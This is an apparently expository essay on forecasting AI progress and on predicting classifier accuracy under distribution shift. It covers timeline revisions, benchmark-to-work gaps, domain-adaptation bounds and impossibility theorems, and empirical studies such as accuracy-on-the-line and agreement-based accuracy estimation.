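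Lifland and Kokotajlo soon had to correct their expectations in the other direction. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, they and several colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, less than three months old, the chance of this had been below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. The scenario was therefore behind schedule on most measurable results, but progress was later ahead of it on the speed of research, which matters most to its plot. Most of the evidence for the 1.7-fold estimate is secret.

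### Wrong trends and misread scores

Many of the misses came from extending the wrong trend. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, as Cotra did to some extent a year later, but progress matched or exceeded the faster trend. Choosing a midpoint is sensible when one can't tell which trend will continue, but the midpoint is likely to be wrong in either case. A forecast with two peaks, one for each trend, would have expressed the uncertainty better.

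Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals, a score of 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. Someone who saw only the first step and kept adding two points would expect 14% at the end. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller on a chart. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

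A forecaster can also predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what it means in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports. METR also found that models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did.

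In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into implied time horizons and comparing these with horizons for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models as of September 1, 2026, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

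These ratios may be too high. The implied horizons are estimates, well beyond the range in which METR's older tasks gave reliable results. Some of the work inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the real horizons, and Naam's data provide little evidence about Anthropic. But METR's account makes a large gap plausible. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its agents did worse when tasks were messier or when people judged the whole result. Its human times come from people new to each task, who are slower than someone who knows the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

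Even among METR's tasks, a user can't predict from a model's time horizon alone which tasks it will complete. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The practical effects of AI lagged behind its benchmark scores only in part. Revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but Todd and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Benchmark tasks are chosen partly because a program can check the answers, and their distribution differs from that of the work people want done. Using a forecast benchmark score to predict performance at work therefore requires forecasting across a distribution shift, even if the forecast of the score is exactly right.

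## What theory allows one to know about shifted data

Learning theory, the mathematics of what one can conclude from a limited number of examples, describes how much a developer can know in advance about a model's performance after a distribution shift. Theorists have proved a strong guarantee for new data from the training distribution. They have also proved that no guarantee covers every possible shift, and have worked out which assumptions would make a guarantee for shifted data possible.

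### The guarantee without a shift

Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on $n$ independent labeled examples from one distribution. Each example counts as 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the observed error rate $\hat\epsilon$ is likely to be from the true error rate $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

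Setting the right side to 5% and solving for $t$ gives a margin of about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 test examples, the observed accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. With 100,000, the margin is 0.43 points. This holds for any classifier and any distribution, so the developer doesn't need to understand how the network works and only has to keep the test examples out of training and model selection.

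A shift breaks one step of this argument. As $n$ grows, the observed error rate approaches the classifier's error rate on the distribution that supplied the test examples. The training distribution is called the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. The error rate observed on source data therefore approaches $\epsilon_S(h)$, the error of classifier $h$ on the source, but the developer wants to know $\epsilon_T(h)$, its error on the target. More source data only makes the estimate of $\epsilon_S(h)$ more precise. A million more test images from NIH and Mount Sinai would not have shown how far the pneumonia classifier's score would fall in Indiana.

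### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on target error for tasks with two possible answers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that training could produce, such as one network with every possible setting of its parameters. For every model $h$ in the class,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

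The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how different the two sets of inputs look to models in the class:

$$d(S,T) = 2\max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

For example, if two models disagree on 2% of source images and 40% of target images, half the divergence is at least 0.38. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the single model in the class with the smallest sum of source and target error. It is large when the two settings need different rules, for instance because two hospitals define pneumonia differently.

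To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. On target data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. By the definition of divergence, they disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these rates gives the bound, because $\epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*) = \lambda$.

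A developer can measure the source error with labeled source data and estimate the divergence without target labels, usually by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier is right a fraction $r$ of the time on equal numbers of each, half the divergence is at least $2r - 1$. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

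Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has a source error of 5%, that a second classifier tells source from target 85% of the time, and that $\lambda$ is known to be 4%. Half the divergence is then at least 0.70, so the bound is at least $0.05 + 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.79$. If the true target error is 8%, the bound is correct but uninformative, since flipping a coin would give an error of only 50%. To guarantee an error below 15%, the second classifier would have to be right less than 53% of the time, which means the two sets of inputs would have to be almost indistinguishable. Data from real hospitals are much easier to tell apart. The network that distinguished X-rays from two departments of Mount Sinai with 100% accuracy would make half the divergence equal to 1, and the bound would exceed 100%.

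The same thing happened when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize positive Amazon product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was book or DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above one half. The estimate was still useful for comparing sources, since classifiers trained on more distant sources made more errors on clothing reviews.

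The bound is loose because it allows for the worst pair of models in the class. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) instead look for one simple rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. Their bound is the source error, plus the increase in disagreement from source to target, plus a margin for sampling error. On a range of image datasets it almost always held, and it stayed informative even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%. The bound assumes that $h$'s disagreement with the true labels increases no more from source to target than its disagreement with the rival does. Apart from sampling error, that assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the developer has to rely on past tests to justify it.

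Developers can also try to reduce the divergence by training a network to ignore whatever distinguishes source from target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that this can make the network discard information it needs to predict the target labels, and that developers cannot observe the resulting error. In that case, the measured divergence falls while $\lambda$ rises.

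### Two worlds that no method can tell apart

A better method could tighten the bound, but it could not remove the need for assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by constructing pairs of situations that no one can tell apart without target labels.

1. Choose source and target distributions that have no inputs in common, such as images from two scanners that leave different marks.
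2. In world A, some rule gives each target input its label. In world B, every target input has the opposite label. The labeled source data and the unlabeled target inputs are the same in both worlds.
3. Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier and the same forecast of that classifier's accuracy.
4. For each target input, the classifier's answer is right in exactly one of the worlds. If its accuracy is $a$ in world A, it is $1 - a$ in world B.

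Any forecast is therefore off by at least $|a - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ in one of the worlds. If $a$ is 0.9, the two accuracies are 90% and 10%, and the safest forecast, 50%, is off by 40 points in both. A forecast can be correct in both worlds only if the classifier's accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

The problem is smaller if most target inputs resemble source inputs and are labeled the same way. If only 5% of target inputs are of a kind missing from the source, the classifier's accuracy on them can change its average accuracy by at most five percentage points. But the classifier could be wrong on all of those inputs, and a forecast of its average accuracy would hardly show it.

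Such cases can occur even under covariate shift, in which no input changes its correct label. In an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the inputs are evenly spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points are the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points are the target and all have label 1. The models can only divide the line at a single cutoff, and any cutoff puts nearly the same fraction of source and target points on each side, so the divergence is tiny. No point changes its label, because no point belongs to both sets. Yet a model that is perfect on the source can be wrong on every target point. The difficulty shows up only in $\lambda$, which is close to 1.

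"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that covariate shift is not enough for successful learning when combined with only a small divergence or only a small $\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is the lowest combined source and target error of any hypothesis in the class. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, but a developer without target labels can't check that $\lambda$ is small.

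Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without labels from the new setting, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one $p(y \mid x)$ in that setting. In general, then, forecasting accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

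The surest way to learn a classifier's accuracy on shifted data is to label some of that data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 randomly chosen labeled X-rays from the new hospital would give the classifier's accuracy there to within about seven percentage points, whatever the shift. But this measures accuracy rather than predicting it, so the developer needs access to the new setting and someone to label the images, and the result may not hold at the next hospital.

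### Assumptions that make accuracy predictable

The first option is to assume covariate shift with overlapping support, meaning that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. The developer can then estimate target error from source examples by giving more weight to those that are more common in the target:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \ne y\}\right]$$

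Here $\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \ne y\}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over the source.

This estimate is unreliable when the source and target barely overlap. Suppose images from one type of scanner make up 0.1% of the source and 20% of the target, so each gets a weight of 200. A source test set of 1,000 images would contain about one of them, and the estimated accuracy would differ by 20 points depending on whether the classifier got that image right.

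Even a large overlap between source and target data doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the target task. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012) gives a worst-case formula in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. For ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white images, it implies that no method could guarantee an error below 10% with 90% confidence from fewer than about 870 trillion examples, even if every image were at least half as common in the source as in the target. Real systems need far fewer, presumably because similar images usually have the same label. Ben-David shows that copying the label of the most similar source example can work under an assumption of this kind.

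Reweighting source data to resemble the target can help or hurt, depending on whether the labels also change. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. A model that must answer 1 below a single cutoff and 0 above it does best on the source with a cutoff of 0.7. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, this model answers 0 to all of them, while reweighting moves the cutoff to 1 and changes every answer to 1. This reduces target error from 100% to zero if the labels have stayed the same, but raises it from zero to 100% if the labels above 0.9 have changed to 0. The example is adapted from a pair by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, who conclude that one can't trust reweighting without knowing more about the shift.

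Under label shift, the developer assumes instead that sick and healthy patients look the same everywhere and only their proportions change. The formula is similar, with weights $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, and the developer can often infer the new proportions from unlabeled images. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose, for example, that half of the source patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The classifier diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow, and shadows appear in 17% of the new hospital's images.

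| Assumption | Implied share with pneumonia | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 10% | 89% |
| Covariate shift | 30% | 83% |

Both rows fit everything the developer can observe without new labels. In practice neither assumption may hold, as in the move to Indiana.

A third approach assumes that some features have a stable causal relation to the label while other correlations vary from place to place. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) recalls that the pneumonia network picked up on the position of a technician's metal marker. Suppose the marker's position agrees with the label 90% of the time at one training hospital and 80% at another, while a real sign of disease agrees with the label 75% of the time at every hospital. (All percentages here are invented.) If a model has to choose one cue, ordinary training favors the marker,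 and the model fails at a hospital where the marker agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A method that accepts only cues equally reliable at every training hospital would choose the real sign. The developer could then forecast an accuracy of 75% wherever the causal relation holds.

The method fails if the marker agrees with the label equally often at each training hospital. If they agreed 90% of the time at both hospitals, the marker would pass the same test as a true cause. A developer with a fixed collection of images also can't move the marker to see whether the diagnosis changes. Bell and Wang describe this inability to intervene as a basic obstacle to finding causes in training data.

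Adding more sources of data does not always help. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) considers a setting where some sources are informative about the target and others are mostly noise. For any given number of examples per source, no method can reliably tell the two kinds apart once there are enough sources. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) examines further assumptions that make learning at least partly possible again.

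*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a more cautious option, in which an algorithm compares the target inputs with the source and either returns a classifier with low error or rejects the new data. This detects shifts in the inputs, but no test on unlabeled inputs can detect a change in the labels alone.

### From possible shifts to actual ones

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible shift, but they don't establish how regular actual shifts are. World B was constructed for a proof, and no real hospital records every healthy patient as sick and every sick one as healthy. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves consider it clear that adapting to new data works in practice.

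Forecasts made without target labels can be accurate. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the classifier's source error, then predict that target error will equal the share of target inputs below the same threshold. For new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points. When familiar classes contained subtypes missing from the training data, they were off by an average of about 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. Rosenfeld and Garg note that anyone who uses such a method assumes that whatever made it work on past shifts will hold for the next one. They compare this to the philosophical problem of induction, which is whether past regularity justifies expecting more of it.

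Extrapolating a scaling law also rests on an assumption that existing data can't verify. Beyond the largest model yet trained, loss could continue along the fitted curve or level off. The existing measurements fit both possibilities, and no theorem rules out the second. Guarantees are therefore impossible for both kinds of prediction, so their absence can't by itself make failures harder to predict than gains.

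Scaling laws and forecasts of accuracy under shift can differ in the evidence for the regularity they assume. A developer can test a scaling law by leaving out the largest model and predicting its loss from the smaller ones. If the training recipe stays fixed, the next model differs from the earlier ones in quantities that the developer chooses and can measure. To test a forecast of accuracy under shift in the same way, the developer needs labeled data from earlier shifts that resemble the next one. However, there is no general measure, comparable to training compute, of how similar two shifts are.

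## Predicting accuracy on new data from accuracy on old data

Researchers may have no general way to compare one shift with another, but they can compare many models on the same shift. They can then often predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. This relationship is as regular as a scaling law on some shifts and hardly exists on others.

### Tests on shifted images

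Researchers first noticed the pattern in 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, and called the new ImageNet test set ImageNetV2. Models did noticeably worse on the new photographs, but the drop was so regular that a model's old score predicted its new one almost exactly.

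Other benchmarks change the data on purpose. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog and random noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images, and ImageNet-C similarly distorts ImageNet photographs. WILDS, a collection from 2021, takes its shifts from practical applications. In its satellite task, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. In its wildlife task, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in microscope images of tissue, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and stains its slides differently.

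Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from large neural networks to simple programs that copy the label of the most similar training image. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data. On most of the shifts, the points fell close to a straight line after a fixed transformation of both scores.

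Very different kinds of model fell on the same line. Making a model larger, training it longer or giving it more data from the original distribution moved it along the line. This held even for models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10.

### The line for ImageNetV2

The transformation is called the probit. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is less than $z$. The probit is the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a value of $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% is as large a change on this scale as going from 50% to 84%. This helps because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages could not continue indefinitely.

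The relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

where $a$ is the slope and $b$ the intercept. For ImageNetV2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated $a = 0.946$ and $b = -0.309$ from 50 networks. The probit of 80% is 0.842, so a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should have a transformed accuracy of $0.946 \times 0.842 - 0.309 \approx 0.487$ on ImageNetV2. Since $\Phi(0.487) \approx 0.69$, the prediction is 69%.

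| Accuracy on ImageNet | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 47% | 57% | 69% | 82% |

The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrinks from 13 points to 8 as models improve. A developer who raises ImageNet accuracy from 80% to 90% should therefore expect a gain of about 13 points on ImageNetV2.

Each shift has its own line. In the table below, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed new accuracy that the line accounts for, and the last column gives the new accuracy that each line predicts for a model with 80% accuracy on the old data.

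| New data | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | Prediction for a model at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test) | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt test) | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 64% |
| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test) | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 64% |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 74% |
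| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 71% |
| Camelyon17 tissue | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 64% |

The first six lines fit almost perfectly. For Camelyon17, the line would predict about 75% accuracy at the new hospital for a model with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals' images. Miller and colleagues found that such models scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Most of this variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

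These fits are retrospective, and each needs labeled examples of the new data. A developer who already has those labels can measure a model's accuracy directly. To forecast, a developer can fit the line to older models and use it to predict how accurate a model that doesn't exist yet will be on the new data. Used this way, the line resembles a scaling law, with accuracy on the old data in place of training compute.

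### Why a line might appear

The divergence bound from learning theory does not explain these lines. It can predict a model's new accuracy precisely only when it guarantees that the new accuracy is close to the old one. On ImageNetV2 the two differ by about 11 points, yet the relationship between them is still almost exact.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that does produce a line. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centers by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centers in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, they proved that

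$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The random movement hardly matters when $d$ is large, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. If the shift brings the centers 30% closer together and leaves the spread unchanged, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82%, and one with 80% drops to about 72%.

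The proof assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. Someone who knew how the models worked could choose a shift that changed exactly the features they relied on. Two models with equal accuracy on the old data could then have very different accuracy on the new data. The same can happen unintentionally if many models rely on a spurious feature and the new setting reverses it.

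The proof also assumes that the shift doesn't change a cloud's shape. This may explain an exception in CIFAR-10-C, where adding noise independently to every pixel gives a poor linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. But they don't claim that their theoretical model describes real photographs, and nobody can yet examine a new shift and calculate whether the models' accuracies will fall close to a line.

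### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a model above it is unusual. The effective robustness of a model $h$ is its distance above the line, in points of accuracy:

$$\rho(h) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + b\big)$$

A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of about 5 points. A network with 90% and 82% would have none, even though it is more accurate on both tests. The measure separates models that are more accurate overall from models that lose less accuracy than expected when the data change.

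Miller and colleagues found that most changes to a model's design or training leave effective robustness near zero. The main exception was pretraining on other data, which helped only in some cases. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, similar pretraining put networks on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains objects photographed from many viewpoints, which is useful when a camera is in an unfamiliar position but not for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

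Networks departed further from the line when they skipped the last stage of training. The CIFAR-10 classes are a subset of the ImageNet classes, so Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks directly on CIFAR-10 photographs and restricted the answers to those ten classes, a method called zero-shot prediction. The networks formed a new line, on which old and new accuracy were closer together. Since these networks had trained on neither version of CIFAR-10, their training gave them no advantage on the old one. The remaining gap suggests that the new photographs are also somewhat harder for current methods.

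They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. Two versions of CLIP landed slightly above the original CIFAR-10 line but below the zero-shot ImageNet networks.

CLIP became well known for its robustness to several kinds of shift. Researchers disagreed about the cause because CLIP differed from earlier models in size, training method and data. Alex Fang and colleagues traced the effect to the data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the decisive factor was the distribution of CLIP's training data, not the amount. A wider range of sources may include images like those in the new test, which more examples from the same narrow source would still lack.

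This explanation also makes effective robustness harder to interpret. A model trained on a large part of the internet may have already seen data like the test data, in which case the test isn't out-of-distribution for that model. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the related possibility that methods designed to cope with distribution shift have produced better results in recent years only because researchers now start from stronger pretrained models.

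Effective robustness can also disappear as a pretrained model is trained on a specific task. Anders Andreassen and colleagues found that such models start above the line and fall toward it as training continues. Their accuracy on the ordinary test rises meanwhile, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the loss.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone who moves a model to a new hospital usually has plenty of new images but few labels for them. One way to estimate the model's accuracy on these images is the method described earlier, which counts how often the model's confidence falls below a threshold set on the old data.

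Baek and colleagues use agreement between models instead. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so anyone can measure agreement without labels. They found that when accuracy lies on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks also lies on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. The method has four steps:

1. Take several networks for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on labeled old data.
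2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on old inputs and how often they agree on new inputs.
3. Apply the probit to both rates and fit a straight line through the pairs.
4. Use that line to convert each network's old accuracy into a prediction of its new accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks gives the same prediction on 90% of old inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair does so on 80% and 68%. After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.85 and an intercept of about −0.25. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 85% accuracy on old data should have about 74% on new data.

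A refined version also takes account of how each network agrees with the others on the new inputs. For networks $h$ and $h'$, write $A$ for the probit of accuracy and $G$ for the probit of agreement. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

$$\frac{A_{\text{OOD}}(h) + A_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = G_{\text{OOD}}(h,h') + a\left(\frac{A_{\text{ID}}(h) + A_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2} - G_{\text{ID}}(h,h')\right)$$

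Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without new labels. Each pair of networks gives one such equation. The method needs at least three networks, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies, because two networks would give only one equation for two unknowns.

Baek and colleagues compared the refined version with the confidence threshold. The table gives the average error of each in percentage points.

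| New data | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 tissue | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Where the line holds, the error is usually about two points or less. CIFAR-10.2 is an exception because its agreement line is steeper than its accuracy line (a slope of 0.839 versus 0.768). For a network with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 68%, about four points more than the accuracy line. The confidence threshold was slightly more accurate on ImageNetV2 but generally inaccurate for networks that did badly on the new data, which are the ones a developer most needs to identify.

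Developers can also use the fit of the agreement line to see, without any labels, when predictions are less trustworthy. On Camelyon17, for example, the line has an $R^2$ of only 0.226. But a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since the agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 fits almost perfectly and still gives errors of about four points.

A developer who has only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training. This method had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. In 2024, Saxena and colleagues extended the approach to foundation models, which are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks.

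Nobody has fully explained why agreement tracks accuracy so well. The relationship holds for neural networks but not for older kinds of classifier, such as random forests, whose agreement lines differ in slope from their accuracy lines. No theorem can guarantee it for every shift, because the same unlabeled data are compatible with opposite labels. If a new hospital's scanner led every network to make the same mistakes, their agreement would stay high while their accuracy fell.

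### Lines that slope downward

Camelyon17 shows that accuracy on old data can be a weak predictor of accuracy on new data. Accuracy on new data can also fall as accuracy on old data rises. Suppose a real cue matches the correct answer 75% of the time in both datasets, while a spurious cue matches it 90% of the time in the old data and 40% in the new. A model that uses only the real cue scores 75% on both. A model that uses the spurious cue on half of its inputs scores 82.5% on the old data and 57.5% on the new, and one that uses only the spurious cue scores 90% and 40%. Across these models, each point gained on the old data comes with a loss of more than two points on the new.

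Teney and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the old hospitals' images and lowered it on the new hospital's. They then used a method that trains copies of the last layer to rely on different features. The resulting models had a much wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. For some networks, accuracy on the new hospital's images at first rose with accuracy on the old hospitals' images, then fell as accuracy on the old images kept rising.

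Teney and colleagues also found downward slopes, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these slopes because of the models those studies compared. Most had trained every model for a fixed time and put all of them on one chart. When Teney and colleagues did the same with their own models, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the old data and widely varying accuracy on the new data.

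On Camelyon17, ordinary training produced the trade-off only within a narrow range of old accuracy, and the clearest examples came from models deliberately trained to differ from one another. Methods that use more knowledge of the task have since beaten all of these models on both old and new images, so the trade-off isn't inherent to the task. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common downward slopes are. Still, on a task that has one, developers who choose the model with the best ordinary test score would reject the models that are most accurate on new data.

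Wrong labels are one cause of downward slopes. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They colored the digits so that color partly predicted the answer in training but was less useful in the new data, and deliberately mislabeled some of the training images. Networks that did better on old data also did better on new data when few labels were wrong, but tended to do worse on new data when many were.

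To fit an image with a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the right answer. Those details may do little harm on old data but can mislead the network when the data change. The researchers also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to the region of the world. For some of these networks, they gave each training label a 50% chance of being corrupted. Among the networks that fit the corrupted labels perfectly, the relationship between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data reversed.

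More data did not help. In a simpler simulation, adding examples always raised accuracy on old data but lowered accuracy on new data when some labels were wrong. Even if the share of wrong labels stays the same, more examples mean more wrong labels to memorize. A developer who extrapolated from accuracy on old data would have correctly predicted the gain there but missed the decline on new data.

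However, Sanyal and colleagues found the reversal only when networks fully memorized the wrong labels. When training stopped earlier or other settings prevented full memorization, the slope for satellite images remained positive, though the relationship was looser than with clean labels. A spurious feature without wrong labels did not cause the reversal either. The risk therefore comes from a combination of conditions, which a developer can partly avoid by checking labels and stopping training in time.

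### Averages that hide failures

Models that are more accurate on old data can also be more accurate on new data overall, yet less accurate on most of it. Suppose model B does better than model A on old data. On 77% of the new examples, A is right 72% of the time and B 70%, but on the other 23%, A is right 60% of the time and B 80%. B then averages about 72% on the new data and A about 69%, although B is less accurate than A on 77% of it.

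Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86. They then searched for the set of images that would make this correlation as negative as possible, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, on which it was −0.60.

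| New data | Correlation on all examples | Largest set found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | about three-quarters |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | Positive | about half |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | about a quarter |
| Drawings and photographs (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% |

A search over tens of thousands of images can turn up almost any pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The negative slope remained, though its strength changed, when the second group contained only types of network that weren't in the first. Randomly chosen sets of images kept the positive slope. The images that models most often got wrong had a slope near zero, so the selected images weren't just the hardest ones.

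Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one such condition was only slightly more common in the selected images (68%) than in the whole collection (61%), so a doctor could not have used it to pick out the set in advance. The search requires labels for the new data and hundreds of trained models. It can reveal a failure hidden by an average, but it can't predict one at a hospital that hasn't labeled its images yet.

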